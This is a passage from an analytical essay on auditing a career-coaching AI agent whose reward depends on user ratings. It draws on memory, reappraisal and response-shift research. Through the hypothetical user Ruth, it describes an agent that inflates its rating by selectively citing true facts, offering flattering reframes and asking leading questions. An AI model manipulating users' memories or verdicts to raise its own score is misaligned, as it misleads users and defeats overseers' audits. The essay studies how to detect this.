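| The person's first account | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| The positive writing exercise | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| New positive details | 12.2% | 14.1% |
| New negative details | 10.9% | 10.7% |

In the comparison group, 79.8% of the details after a week came from the first account and 8.1% were new positive ones. After two months, the positive group had not forgotten much more than the comparison group, still reporting 72.9% of their original details against 80.3%. They kept most of each memory and added some positive details to their accounts. The coders compared people's accounts with one another, not with the events, so they could not tell whether a new positive detail was accurately recalled or invented.

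Speer and colleagues designed the third experiment to test whether the change depends on timing, as the reconsolidation theory predicts. It had 72 participants in three groups:

1. The first group recalled their memories, looked for positive meaning ten minutes later and came back for a test after 24 hours.
2. The second group did the same but took the test soon afterwards, before an updated memory would have had time to settle.
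3. The third group waited a day between recalling the memories and looking for positive meaning, by which time the memories should have been stable again. Their test came a further day later.

Only the people who worked on freshly recalled memories and took the test a day later felt better about those memories than about others they had only recalled. Direct comparisons favoured this group over each of the other two, but the overall test for a difference in the exercise's effect across the three groups was not significant. The evidence for reconsolidation is therefore tentative, though the improvement over two months does not depend on it. If the timing result is correct, a survey straight after a coaching conversation could miss a change that would appear the next day. Ruth's agent talked to her several times before the app asked for a rating, so its earlier remarks had time to take effect.

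The unpleasant details are worth keeping because negative memories help people avoid what harmed them before, as Bachfischer and Harris (2025) point out in *Controlling unwanted memories*. Reframing that adds a lesson to Ruth's memory of the lost evenings leaves that protection largely intact, but if the lesson replaces the memory, she loses a reason to ask the next employer about hours.

### Changing a verdict with true examples

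One person can change another's verdict without telling them anything false. Patihis and Herrera (2024), in *Reappraising a Parent can Occur With Non-suggestive Questions*, recruited 301 American adults online and gave some of them five short writing prompts. One group wrote about recent occasions when their mother had shown warmth, generosity, competence and similar qualities, and another wrote about recent occasions when she had lacked them. Of two comparison groups, one wrote about a teacher's failings and the other wrote nothing. Everyone then rated their mother on these qualities from 1 to 5, and reported how much happiness, interest, sadness and anger they felt towards her now and remembered feeling at three ages in childhood.

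People rated their mothers 4.11 on average after writing good examples, 2.87 after writing bad ones and 3.67 if they had written nothing. The bad examples lowered the rating by 0.80 points, nearly twice as much as the good ones raised it. The groups also differed in how happy they currently felt towards their mothers.

Childhood memories shifted less. People who had written good examples remembered more childhood happiness towards their mother than people who had written bad ones, by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The groups did not differ significantly in remembered interest, sadness or anger. Remembered happiness was more closely related to people's current view of their mother than to their mood, which suggests that the prompts did more than change their mood. The groups still differed in remembered happiness after two weeks, but this difference had faded by four weeks, while the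 differences in current feelings lasted the full four weeks.

The prompts didn't suggest any false events. Participants chose their own examples, and the wording of the request determined which kind of example they looked for. A person's overall view seems to depend on whatever has just come to mind, so a one-sided selection of true examples can produce a one-sided view. Patihis and Herrera note that memory researchers typically told therapists that avoiding false suggestions was enough to keep the risk of distortion low. They now think that truthful discussion carries a risk too, and ask whether informed consent to therapy should cover it.

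An auditor who checks the agent's conversations only for false statements could therefore approve a very one-sided conversation. Ruth did negotiate her contract, and she probably does know more about what she will not accept, but a fair conversation would also have covered the predictable hours she asked for and did not get.

The second experiment gave weaker results. First, 302 people answered the questions about their mothers without any prompts. Eight weeks later, 202 of them returned and wrote either good or bad examples. The two groups' ratings of their mothers again differed, at 3.83 and 3.02, and so did their current happiness towards them. Remembered childhood happiness no longer differed significantly between the groups, whether or not the researchers took people's earlier answers into account. After another eight weeks, the groups did not differ in current or remembered emotions.

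Patihis and Herrera suspect that people recalled their earlier answers and stayed close to them. The first experiment may also have overstated the effect on memory. Both experiments provide evidence of a shift in how people currently see someone, but they offer little reason to think that one short exercise permanently alters childhood memories. An agent that talks to someone for months has many more opportunities to influence them, but we can't estimate its effect from a single writing task.

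An early rating from Ruth would loosen the link between her verdict and the agent's reward. If people do tend to stick to their earlier answers, it might also make her view harder to shift.

### How an ineffective course came to look useful

People also revise the past when nobody has asked them to think about it differently. Conway and Ross (1984) showed this in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*. Students who had signed up for a study skills course rated their own skills, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to the course or a waiting list. When the course ended, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while those on the waiting list showed no consistent error.

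The course did not improve students' grades. But students who had taken it expected better grades than those on the waiting list, and later remembered their grades for that term as higher than they were. They had hoped to improve, and remembering a lower starting point made it look as if they had. The researchers asked students to recall their original answers, not to re-rate their old skills, so the error was at least partly one of memory and not just the result of a stricter standard.

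A mistake of this kind can make almost any help look effective. *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* describes 26 causes of this illusion in therapy and warns clinicians against judging whether a treatment helps by informal observation. A coaching agent could benefit from the same mistake if its users remembered their careers before they used it as worse than they were.

Researchers disagree about why people do this. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* summarises one explanation, that people infer their past from their present using a theory about how much they have changed. Someone who believes that courses work will infer a poor starting point, while someone who believes that people stay the same will make the past too similar to the present. *From chump to champ* (2001) proposed instead that people run down who they were long ago in order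 to think better of themselves now. It found that they do this even when ratings made at the time show no improvement. But *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024), which reports six experiments with 1,796 participants, found no evidence of such a motive.

On either explanation, Ruth could have revised her view without any help from the agent. She also gave up a secure job for the move, so she has her own reason to see it as worthwhile. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* illustrates this tendency, known as effort justification, with a lawyer who works hard to become a partner, finds the job disappointing and then decides it is excellent after all. To estimate how much the agent contributed, the firm would have to compare users who discussed a failed move with the agent to similar users who did not. Without that comparison, an auditor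 may blame the agent for a change that would have happened anyway.

### When the standard changes

A student who remembers an old rating correctly but would now answer differently has not necessarily made a mistake, unlike one who misremembers it. Health researchers call this a response shift when the new answer comes from changed standards, priorities or concepts and not from a changed condition. They worry about it because illness and treatment can alter how patients judge their quality of life, which makes ratings from before and after hard to compare.

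*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* describes the three usual types of change. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standards, as when a patient who has been through severe pain starts to call an old ache mild. Reprioritisation is a change in values, as when time with family comes to matter more than work. Reconceptualisation is a change in what an idea means to the person, as when a patient who used to think of quality of life as physical fitness now includes friendship in it.

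All three could happen to Ruth. After the young company, one late evening a week might seem like nothing. She might come to care more about responsibility than about hours. Or she might start counting any move that taught her something as a good one, and that change of standard would be hard to separate from a change of meaning.

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as a response shift. Some include any change in how people arrive at an answer if it explains an otherwise unexpected change in their ratings. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* treats such a change as a possible cause of response shift, not as the shift itself. It also explains that the problem is hard to solve because self-ratings can't be checked against an instrument of known accuracy, as a thermometer can, and each person serves as their own standard.

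Whether a response shift is a bias or a benefit depends largely on what the rating is for. Researchers who want to know whether an operation improved a patient's mobility should treat it as a bias, because a patient who has lowered their expectations may report progress without moving any better. For the patient, however, the shift can be a benefit. A person with a permanent injury who comes to value what they can still do is not making an error, and helping them do so may be the whole purpose of the therapy.

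A new standard can also be better informed. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* quotes participants who were surprised by how well they felt after treatment, including one who said "I never knew that I could feel like this". Such a patient may have rated their health too favourably at first because they had nothing better to compare it with.

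Better standards can even hide progress. In *Helpers' Self-Assessment Biases Before and after Helping Skills Training*, novice helpers improved on objective measures after training, but their ratings of their own skills did not rise to match. Afterwards they also rated the quality of their sessions lower than the people they were helping did. They may have learned enough to notice their own faults. The study-skills course showed the opposite pattern, because its students remembered an improvement although the course had failed.

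A change in the user's standard deserves particular attention when the agent's reward depends on the user's rating. Ruth asked for predictable hours and took a job without them. If she later decides that hours matter less than experience, the agent's advice looks better even though she has learned nothing new about the job. She may have a good reason, such as a change in her circumstances. Her father may have moved in with her brother, leaving her evenings free. The change would be much more suspicious if the only new influence was an agent that kept praising experience and never mentioned hours.

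### What a then-test can and cannot separate

Researchers often use a then-test to detect recalibration. It asks people to rate their earlier state again from their current perspective. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* describes a then-test with patients who had undergone surgery for a brain tumour. Six months after the baseline ratings, patients rated their current health and immediately afterwards re-rated their health at baseline. A research nurse stressed that they should not try to remember and copy their old answers.

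Suppose a coaching client rates their working life at 4 out of 10 before coaching and at 6 afterwards, and then re-rates the earlier period as 3. The usual comparison gives an improvement of 6 − 4 = 2. The then-test gives 6 − 3 = 3, assuming the client applied today's standard to both periods. The two ratings of the earlier period differ by 3 − 4 = −1, and researchers who use the then-test attribute this gap to recalibration.

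That attribution is correct only if the client remembers the earlier period accurately. Let x be the client's working life as it was, and x̂ the version they now remember. Let f_old and f_new be the old and new standards, each of which turns a working life into a score. Then

f_new(x̂) − f_old(x) = [f_new(x) − f_old(x)] + [f_new(x̂) − f_new(x)]

The first bracket is the effect of the changed standard, and the second is the effect of faulty memory. Together they must equal −1, but many pairs of numbers do:

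| Possible explanation | Effect of standard | Effect of memory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client has learned how good a working life can be | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| The client remembers the period as worse than it was | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A stricter standard, partly hidden by a rosier memory | −3 | +2 | −1 |

Nobody can tell from the three ratings which explanation is right. Under the first, the client may have gained a better standard, and 3 is a fair description of the earlier period. Under the second, the client has made the same mistake as the students on the study-skills course, and the extra point of improvement is an illusion. Asking more clients would not settle the question, because averaging removes random errors but not a shared tendency to remember the past as worse than it was.

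*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study that used the then-test with patients after knee ligament surgery, notes that there is still no valid way to separate recalibration from faulty recall in such a test. To allow for memory errors, it counts only gaps of at least a tenth of the scale as meaningful. The coaching client's gap of one point out of ten would just meet this threshold, but its cause would still be unclear.

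The result also depends on when and how researchers ask. In *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, women with breast cancer re-rated, on two later occasions, what their quality of life had been at the start of the study. Their first re-rating of overall health averaged 0.6 points below the original, which was not a significant difference, but their second averaged 3.7 points below, which was. For fatigue and loss of appetite, only the first re-rating differed significantly from the original. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011), in *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data*, compared four survey designs and obtained the least biased estimates when people rated the present and the past on separate forms.

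People also sometimes rate their past ability higher in hindsight. In *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning*, 335 participants in practical medical courses rated themselves in 35 areas before the course and later re-rated that earlier ability. The re-ratings differed significantly from the originals in 23 areas and were higher in 22 of them. An auditor therefore cannot correct such ratings by assuming a typical error and subtracting it.

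Discussing notes made at the time can reveal why a person's ratings changed, which the scores alone cannot show. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of a patient called Bill, who sees his doctor six months after a prostate operation. Bill rates his health now at 5 out of 10 and his health six months ago at 9, so it appears to have got much worse. But the doctor's file shows that he rated it only 3 at the time, and by that comparison it has improved. Bill explains that he had not known how bad the symptoms could get, which points to a changed standard. When the doctor reads out the old notes, Bill also realises that he had forgotten how anxious he used to be, which is a failure of memory.

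The firm that runs the career-coaching agent can do something similar for Ruth. It has records of what she wanted when she signed up and of anything she told the agent while she was in the new job. An auditor can compare these records with her present account. The auditor can also ask her separately what happened, how it felt, what she now looks for in a job and what she makes of the episode, since a single rating would blend all four answers.

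The firm could also ask new users to rate a few short descriptions of invented jobs, which survey researchers call anchoring vignettes, and to rate them again months later. Because the descriptions stay the same and Ruth can reread them, the comparison depends little on her memory. If she rates a job with long hours much higher the second time, her standard has probably changed. The method assumes that she judges an invented job by the same standard as her own, which she may not, and it works only if the firm collects the first ratings before anything goes wrong.

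The auditor should examine her view of the hospital as closely as her view of the new job. If she now thinks worse of the hospital than she did while she worked there, the advice to leave it looks better, even if her opinion of the young company is unchanged. She may be remembering how dull the work was, which she complained about from the start. But if she now recalls drawbacks she never mentioned until the agent brought them up, the auditor should find out whether they were real.

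## Is the new account accurate?

Ruth can use evidence to judge whether the hospital really had the drawbacks she now remembers. Cognitive therapists would have her list the evidence for and against that thought, as the programmer did with the lost hackathon. An auditor can split the trouble into its parts, then do the same with the agent's remark that nobody could have foreseen it.

| What went wrong | Supports "nobody could have foreseen it" | Counts against it |
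|---|---|---|
| Work spilled into evenings and weekends | A few complaints do not prove that every post there has long hours | Several former employees had complained publicly |
| The promised responsibility never appeared | The company had promised it | Nothing known so far |
| The company cut her position | Nobody knows of a warning | Young companies are usually less secure than hospitals |

On this evidence, the long hours were foreseeable and most of the rest was not. The test compares the new account with the old one, so Ruth's earlier view has to be checked too. She blamed herself for the move, but too much, because she had told the agent that she needed predictable hours and it recommended the job anyway. The new account understates the agent's responsibility. A more accurate account would have relieved some of her guilt and probably lowered her rating of the advice.

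### Changing minds or guiding discovery

Making two lists gives little protection if the same interested party fills in both. Psychology Tools' *Socratic Method / Socratic Questioning / Socratic Dialogue* quotes Beck's original training manual for cognitive therapy, which told therapists to use "questioning rather than disputation and indoctrination". The joint inquiry Beck had in mind is called collaborative empiricism or guided discovery, which the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy treats as parallel terms.

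Questions can steer people too. In 1993 the psychologist Christine Padesky gave a lecture called *Socratic Questioning: Changing Minds or Guiding Discovery?* She recalls in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (2019) that many cognitive therapists at the time taught questioning as a way to change clients' minds, while she thought it should guide discovery. A therapist who wants to change a client's mind already has an answer in mind and asks questions until the client gives it. Such questions "imply there is one truth the client is missing", as Padesky puts it in a passage Copland quotes in *Staff Perspective*. A therapist who guides discovery does not yet know what the two of them will find.

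Padesky divides the process into four stages. Her example is a client who says "I looked so weird at the party":

1. **Informational questions.** The therapist asks who was there and how the client knows. The client might also act out the look for a phone photo and compare it with the picture in their head.
2. **Empathic listening.** The therapist attends to the client's distress and also to what is missing from the story, such as any comment from another guest.
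3. **Summaries.** They write down what has come up, in the client's exact words.
4. **Analytical and synthesising questions.** The therapist asks what the client makes of it all, and how it fits with the original belief.

The client therefore sees the evidence before anyone draws a conclusion, and the client is the one who draws it. The *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale Manual* (2023) describes this attitude in terms of behavior an observer can look for. Therapists should follow the data rather than aim for a predetermined endpoint, show as much curiosity about facts that don't fit as about facts that do, and revise their plan when they learn something unexpected. An auditor could score an agent's conversations the same way. Ruth's agent would score badly because it told her its conclusions instead of examining the evidence with her.

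Little research has tested whether guided discovery works better than plain instruction. Padesky describes an experiment in which lay observers watched a ten-minute video of therapy for panic disorder. They preferred the therapist who drew the information out of the client to one who presented it, and thought that session more helpful. According to *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), the few studies available suggest that Socratic questioning reduces depression from one session to the next, particularly in patients with a pessimistic bias, but nobody has studied its effect on how patients fare by the end of therapy. These studies measured symptoms and impressions, so they do not show that clients end up with truer beliefs.

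Therapists consider whether an idea is helpful as well as whether it is true. By 2019 Padesky was also asking clients which of the ideas on the page would be most helpful to them, and how they would like things to be. The question about helpfulness comes after the evidence because a client who asks only what would help may settle on a comforting idea that the evidence does not support.

### Scoring a reframe for rationality

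Sharma and colleagues, whose study supplied the example of the lost hackathon, quantified parts of this tradition so that a language model could suggest reframes. Working with mental health professionals, they described a reframe by seven attributes: whether it addresses a thinking trap, and how rational, positive, empathic, actionable, specific and readable it is. Because rationality and positivity are separate attributes, a reframe can score high on one and low on the other.

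Positivity was the easier of the two to measure. The researchers used a classifier that had learned to recognise sentiment in tweets. For rationality, they had the language model GPT-3 produce the most plausible reasons for a reframe and the most plausible reasons against it. They then tested each reason in the same way, by asking for the reasons behind it. In simplified notation, the reasoning strength of a reframe R is

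RS(R) = P(sound) × average RS of the reasons for R − P(flawed) × average RS of the reasons against R

P(sound) and P(flawed) are the probabilities the model gives to "sound" and "flawed" as the next word after "This reframed thought is". A prediction that the programmer will win every future hackathon should score low, because good reasons for it are hard to find. The scores correlated only moderately with mental health practitioners' judgements (0.45 for rationality and 0.55 for positivity).

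A larger limitation is that the model relies on the user's own description of the situation. Suppose Ruth has never heard about the former employees' complaints, so her story omits them. "Nobody could have foreseen the trouble" may get a high score because nothing in her story contradicts it. The formula measures only how well a reframe follows from what the user has said, so an auditor also needs to know what the user hasn't been told.

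The team then tested the tool for a month on the website of Mental Health America, a US charity, with 2,067 visitors. Participants described a situation and a negative thought, saw several reframes in random order and chose the one they found most relatable, helpful and memorable. Within each set, the researchers varied one attribute at random:

| Attribute varied | Chose the version with more of it | Chose the version with less of it |
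|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 39.7% | 25.5% |
| Specificity | 39.2% | 27.4% |
| Positivity | 29.6% | 38.3% |

Other participants each saw a single reframe and rated it from 1 to 5. They rated more rational reframes as more relatable than less rational ones (3.91 against 3.53), and reframes that addressed a thinking trap as more helpful than those that did not (3.39 against 3.19). Three practitioners compared the output of different models. They gave the lowest helpfulness score, 2.40 out of 5, to an older system built only for positive reframing, and gave the new tool 4.11.

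People in distress, then, do not simply choose the most positive reframe. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a very positive thought may be hard to adopt when someone is already upset. This is mildly reassuring about agents that learn from users' choices, but it does not ensure that their reframes are accurate. An agent trained on these choices would learn to be empathic, specific and only moderately positive, and a false statement can have all three qualities. For example, "Nobody could have foreseen the trouble" is only moderately positive, but it could still be false. The study also did not follow participants to see whether the reframes they chose held up, and it did not measure clinical outcomes.

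### Newer reframing tools

Later work has mostly made the tools more conversational. *Crisp* (2025) spreads the reframing over several turns of supportive dialogue and judges the result by much the same attributes. It describes highly positive reframes as potentially better for a patient's mood and motivation, which seems to conflict with what the website's visitors chose. Both could be true, since people may pass over a very cheerful sentence in a list and still feel better after hearing one. *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating, and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that prompting an ordinary model to reason gave better results on reframing tasks than using models trained specifically to reason, but better reasoning still cannot supply facts missing from the user's story.

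Some developers have gone back to asking questions. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026) criticises earlier systems for not controlling when or why they ask Socratic questions, and offers a framework that plans both. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that offers no reframes of its own but asks users 11 questions, from what happened to how a change of perspective might affect their future reactions. After one session, 100 employees of a technology company rated the stress of their situation 0.29 points lower on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have calmed down anyway.

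In the eighth question, the chatbot asks whether the event justifies the intensity of the user's thoughts and feelings, which invites the user to weigh evidence. In the ninth, it asks how seeing the event as a challenge rather than a threat could alter their response, and in the tenth, what new perspectives would let them view these challenges as opportunities. Someone whose employer has broken a promise may have good grounds to see a threat, but the ninth and tenth questions leave little room for that answer. They point towards a conclusion even though the chatbot doesn't state one. This may do little harm in a stress exercise with no stake in the user's verdict. But if Ruth's agent asked what opportunities her move had opened up, it could get the same favourable verdict as before, and the transcript would look more like guided discovery.

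Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied how people feel about a tool that rewrites their story. In the summer of 2024, 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience and then read a version that GPT-4o had reframed. Most felt less negative afterwards. They also felt the new text was less authentic and less their own, but closer to the person they aspired to be. Some saw the tool as a mirror that validated them. Some saw it as another self, which could motivate or alienate them. Others saw it as an outsider and scrutinised its version as they would anyone's advice.

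Yang and colleagues recommend giving users more control over the text and drawing more on their personal context, so that they keep a sense of ownership. That is sensible for a therapy tool. But the feeling that "this isn't quite me" also gives people a reason to check what they are reading. An agent that had learned to write exactly as Ruth thinks would remove that reason, though it would still have a stake in her verdict.

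In both 2026 studies, the participants' own stories were the only record of what had happened, so neither study could show whether anyone's view became more accurate.

### When there is a first rating to compare

Research on children's pain has an advantage here, because someone usually asks the child how much it hurts at the time. A researcher can later ask how much it hurt back then and subtract:

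b = remembered rating − first rating

If a child rated an injection at 5 out of 10 and remembers it a week later as 8, b is 3 and the child has exaggerated the pain. If the child remembers it as 2, b is −3 and the child remembers less pain than they reported. Most children remember their pain accurately or as milder than they first reported, but up to a quarter exaggerate it. In *Parent–Child Reminiscing about Past Pain as a Preparatory Technique*, Pavlova, Orr and Noel (2020) explain that children who remember more pain than they reported tend to suffer more at the next procedure, and that in experiments with young children, remembered pain predicted later pain better than the first rating did.

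Researchers have therefore tried to correct the exaggerated memories. In a trial with 50 children with leukaemia, half did a brief exercise to reframe their memories between lumbar punctures, in which a doctor inserts a needle into the lower back. Compared with children who received only attention, those who did the exercise were less distressed while waiting for the next puncture, and at the one after that they were less distressed during the procedure as well.

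Later trials taught parents to do the reframing. As Pavlova, Lund and colleagues (2022) describe in *A memory-reframing intervention to reduce pain in youth undergoing major surgery*, parents learn to:

- talk about the good parts of the experience and avoid words such as "hurt" and "sore";
- notice and correct exaggerated memories of the pain;
- praise the child's bravery and recall what helped the child cope.

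Among children who had their tonsils out, those whose parents used this approach later exaggerated the pain less when remembering it than those in a comparison group. Pavlova, Lund and colleagues then tried it with older children after spinal or chest surgery, but their funding ran out, and the 17 children who finished were too few to show whether it worked.

The approach did not work with vaccinations. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Parent-Led Memory-Reframing Intervention to Reduce Distress*, Pavlova, Pirwani and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 74 children, most aged four or five, to one of three groups. All parents received advice on managing needle pain. Parents in the second group also received a leaflet and video on reframing, and parents in the third received these and talked with an instructor. About a week after their first COVID-19 vaccination, children in the three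 groups did not differ significantly in how much pain or fear they remembered, and they did not differ at the second vaccination either.

This is weak evidence that reframing fails. The researchers had calculated that they needed 158 children, and nobody observed whether parents held the conversations. More than half of the parents also reported no overly distressing memories in their children, so many families may have had nothing to correct.

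The instructors told parents that they must not lie. If a child had really been upset and remembered it, the parent had to acknowledge the distress before helping the child see it differently. Ruth's agent had no similar rule about the hours she had asked for.

The trials defined success less strictly than that rule does. Researchers counted both accurate and overly mild memories as successes, since both seem to protect children from distress at the next procedure. A child might rate the pain at 5 and, without the conversation, come to remember it as 8. A conversation that lowers the remembered rating to 2 replaces one error with another of the same size, but the trials would score it at least as highly as one that restores the rating to 5. A test of accuracy should use the size of the error, |b|, and ignore its direction.

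A memory that is too mild probably does no harm to a four-year-old who needs the second injection anyway. It is more likely to harm Ruth, because she still has to choose her next job.

### Reasons not to insist on accuracy

Some therapists and psychologists think that accuracy is too strict a standard, or the wrong one. In *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982), the psychoanalyst Donald Spence distinguished two ways an account can be true. It has historical truth if it corresponds to what happened, and narrative truth if it is coherent, explains what had been left unexplained and feels right to the person. When a patient describes their childhood decades later, putting it into words has already shaped the account, and the analyst usually has no independent record to check it against. Spence thought that an interpretation could help such a patient by making sense of their life, whether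 or not it recovered a fact.

That argument depends on having no record to check, as with what a mother meant by a remark in 1950. In Ruth's case, anyone can check whether the complaints about her employer were online the week she resigned. Spence was also criticising analysts who mistook a persuasive story for recovered history. On his terms, Ruth may find narrative truth in the idea that the move taught her to stand up for herself, as long as nobody uses it to settle what the agent could have known.

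Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown went further in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), arguing that some inaccuracy is normal in healthy people. They reviewed evidence that most people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future, and proposed that these positive illusions help them to be happy and productive. Other psychologists, including Randall Colvin and Jack Block, disputed whether the evidence supported this. Even if Taylor and Brown were right, they were writing about illusions about oneself and one's prospects. Ruth might benefit from thinking she is a slightly better negotiator than she is, but it is much harder to see what she gains from thinking her adviser was more careful than it was, especially when she has to decide whether to rely on it again.

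Imagery rescripting raises a different problem, because the therapist deliberately has patients imagine something that never happened. Recher, Rohde and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted memory reactivation during sleep improves emotional memory modulation following imagery rescripting*, used it with 80 healthy volunteers who each had a distressing memory of something like bullying or rejection. After examining the negative belief attached to the memory, each volunteer imagined the scene three times. They first relived it as their younger self, then watched it as their present self. The third time, their present self stepped in, confronted the people responsible and comforted the younger self. The session ended on a positive image, such as a hug between the two.

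After the rescripting, the memories were less distressing and less vivid. The changes across the five measured features were large, ranging from 0.76 to 1.66 standard deviations. But all 80 volunteers did the rescripting, and the researchers randomized only which words they heard in their sleep on the following nights, so the figures compare people with themselves before the session.

The accuracy test should apply to what a person comes to believe, not to what they knowingly imagine. A stricter reading would wrongly reject this treatment. The volunteers imagined a scene that could not have occurred, since no adult can go back and defend the child they once were, so they had no reason to revise their belief about who did what. They could still revise a conclusion such as "I deserved it", which may well have been false. Similarly, an agent could invite Ruth to picture herself refusing to work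 on a Saturday, as long as it did not tell her that she had refused.

In *The Normativity of Memory Modification* (2008), Matthew Liao and Anders Sandberg set limits on how far people may trade accuracy for comfort by using drugs and other technologies that could weaken or alter memories. Someone who changes a memory may lose part of the truth about their own life, and with it some self-knowledge. They may also lose a fitting reaction to a wrong, or fail to meet an obligation that depends on remembering. Liao and Sandberg still leave the choice to the individual, as long as the change does not harm other people or the individual in certain ways, and the individual has no duty to remember.

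These conditions apply to Ruth's case even though nobody has given her a drug. Her father relies on her in the evenings, so he would also suffer if she forgot what the hours were like and took a similar job. Her anger at the agent may be a fitting reaction to careless advice, and a complaint from her might spare other users the same recommendation. Liao and Sandberg also assume that people make the choice about their own memories, but in Ruth's case an adviser with an interest in the result did most of the choosing.

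A workable rule is to require accuracy when a belief will guide a decision or settle who was responsible, and to allow more leeway in how a person makes sense of everything else. The agent's claim about foresight both guides a decision and settles responsibility, so it has to be accurate.

### Two true accounts of Ruth's move

Suppose the firm corrects the agent so that it never says anything false. It could still give Ruth this account:

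> You were bored at the hospital and wanted more responsibility. The new company promised it, along with a better title. You negotiated a contract for the first time. The company then broke its promise and cut your position. You now know what you will not accept from an employer.

Someone who was angry with the agent could give her another:

> You told the agent that you needed predictable hours because you look after your father. Former employees had complained publicly about long hours at the company. The agent recommended the job without mentioning these complaints, and you gave up a secure post to take it. The job took up your evenings and weekends, and then you lost it.

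Every sentence in both accounts is true. The first never mentions hours and leaves Ruth to infer that only the company was at fault. The second leaves out how much she wanted to get away from the hospital, and it implies that the agent's silence caused both the lost evenings and the lost job.

The agent can choose among many true accounts. Suppose that 12 facts bear on the move, and that six would each raise Ruth's rating by 0.2 stars while the other six would each lower it by 0.2. There are 495 ways to choose four facts to mention. In 15 of them all four facts are favourable, which adds 0.8 stars without any false statement. An agent that picked facts at random would produce such an account about 3% of the time, while an agent that maximises its rating would always produce one.

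An agent can give a one-sided account without scheming. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders said ChatGPT helped them see themselves less negatively by reminding them of their accomplishments and roles. Those reminders were selective too, but that selectivity may make the picture fairer for someone who can see only their failures. What an agent should bring up depends on what the person is already leaving out. Ruth came to the agent dwelling on her own mistakes, so it was reasonable to bring up the contract. She was also leaving out the public complaints, which she may not have known about.

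### What a fair selection would include

A fair account of the move has to start from what Ruth asked for, and that means both the responsibility and the predictable hours. It should cover what the agent could have found out before she resigned and how strong that evidence was, since a handful of complaints is a reason to ask the employer some questions and not proof of what the job would be like. It should also keep bad advice apart from bad luck. For Ruth, it might go like this:

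> You wanted more responsibility and needed predictable hours. The company promised the responsibility but didn't deliver it, and I know of no sign beforehand that it wouldn't. There were public complaints about its hours, and I should have told you about them so that you could ask before you resigned. I don't know of any warning that your position was at risk. You did negotiate your own contract. The hospital job did bore you, but it was secure.

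This version keeps most of the comfort of the flattering one. It leaves open whether the move was worth it, which depends on how much Ruth values what she got out of it. She can still discover the answer when the agent asks, as Padesky would, what she makes of it all.

The agent need not say all of this in its first reply, since Padesky also puts listening before analysis. An auditor should judge which facts the agent chose to mention over the whole series of conversations, up to when the app asks for a rating. If the agent raises the awkward facts only after that, or never, the early comfort has helped the agent's score.

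Fairness of this kind can be estimated. Let F be all the relevant facts, S the ones that the agent mentioned, and v the average rating that readers give the advice after seeing a set of facts. The distortion from selection is then

v(S) − v(F)

The auditor would recruit people with no stake, tell them what Ruth had asked for, and show half of them the agent's account and the other half the full record. If the first group gives the advice four stars and the second gives it two, the omissions raised the rating by two stars. The same story with a friend's advice can serve as a control, as in the earlier check for general gentleness.

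If the agent compiles the full record, F, it can leave the complaints out of that as well, and the two groups will agree. The auditor therefore has to assemble F from Ruth's first messages, the agent's logs and what was public on the day she resigned, and should ask Ruth whether anything is missing.

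## Did the person know and agree?

Even if the agent had given Ruth the fair account of the move, complaints included, she would not have known that her verdict counts towards the agent's reward. She could also ask the agent to cheer her up, know exactly what it was doing and still come away with a false belief. An auditor therefore needs to test consent separately from accuracy.

When Ruth signed up, she agreed to coaching and to let the firm use her ratings "to improve the service". Whether that covers what followed depends on how specific consent has to be. Psychotherapists faced this problem long before software firms did.

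### What a client agrees to in therapy

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to tell clients, as early as feasible, about the nature and likely course of therapy, the fees, any involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality. Psychologists must also give clients a chance to ask questions. If a treatment has no generally recognised techniques, they must also explain its risks and the alternatives.

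A client's agreement simply to be helped is too vague to protect anyone, since it would cover hypnosis as easily as conversation. At the other extreme, a therapist can't get permission for each reframing before offering it, because describing a new way of seeing a bankruptcy in enough detail for the client to refuse it already offers it. A therapist who guides discovery, as Padesky recommends, doesn't even know beforehand what the new view will be.

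It is more practical to ask for agreement to a kind of change and a method. Cognitive therapists usually do this in the first sessions, when they explain that interpretations affect feelings and that therapist and client will examine the client's interpretations together. The client can then recognise the method when the therapist uses it, and object. In 1988 Charles Lidz, Paul Appelbaum and Alan Meisel contrasted consent as a single event, such as signing a form, with consent as a process that continues throughout treatment. Consent as a process suits therapy better, because neither therapist nor client can foresee at the start which memories will come up weeks later.

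Therapists disagree about how much to explain to clients. Charlotte Blease, Scott Lilienfeld and John Kelley argued in 2016 that clients cannot give informed consent without accurate information about the evidence for a treatment. Others worry that a long list of risks may put off people who need help, and that a warning can cause the effect it describes.

Patihis and Herrera raise a harder case, because the risk they found comes from ordinary, truthful conversation. They suggest that therapists might tell clients that talking about a parent or partner can lower their opinion of that person, perhaps harming the client's life. They also propose measuring clients' feelings towards parents and partners before and after therapy, since therapists have encouraged people to talk about their parents for more than a century without checking for this side effect.

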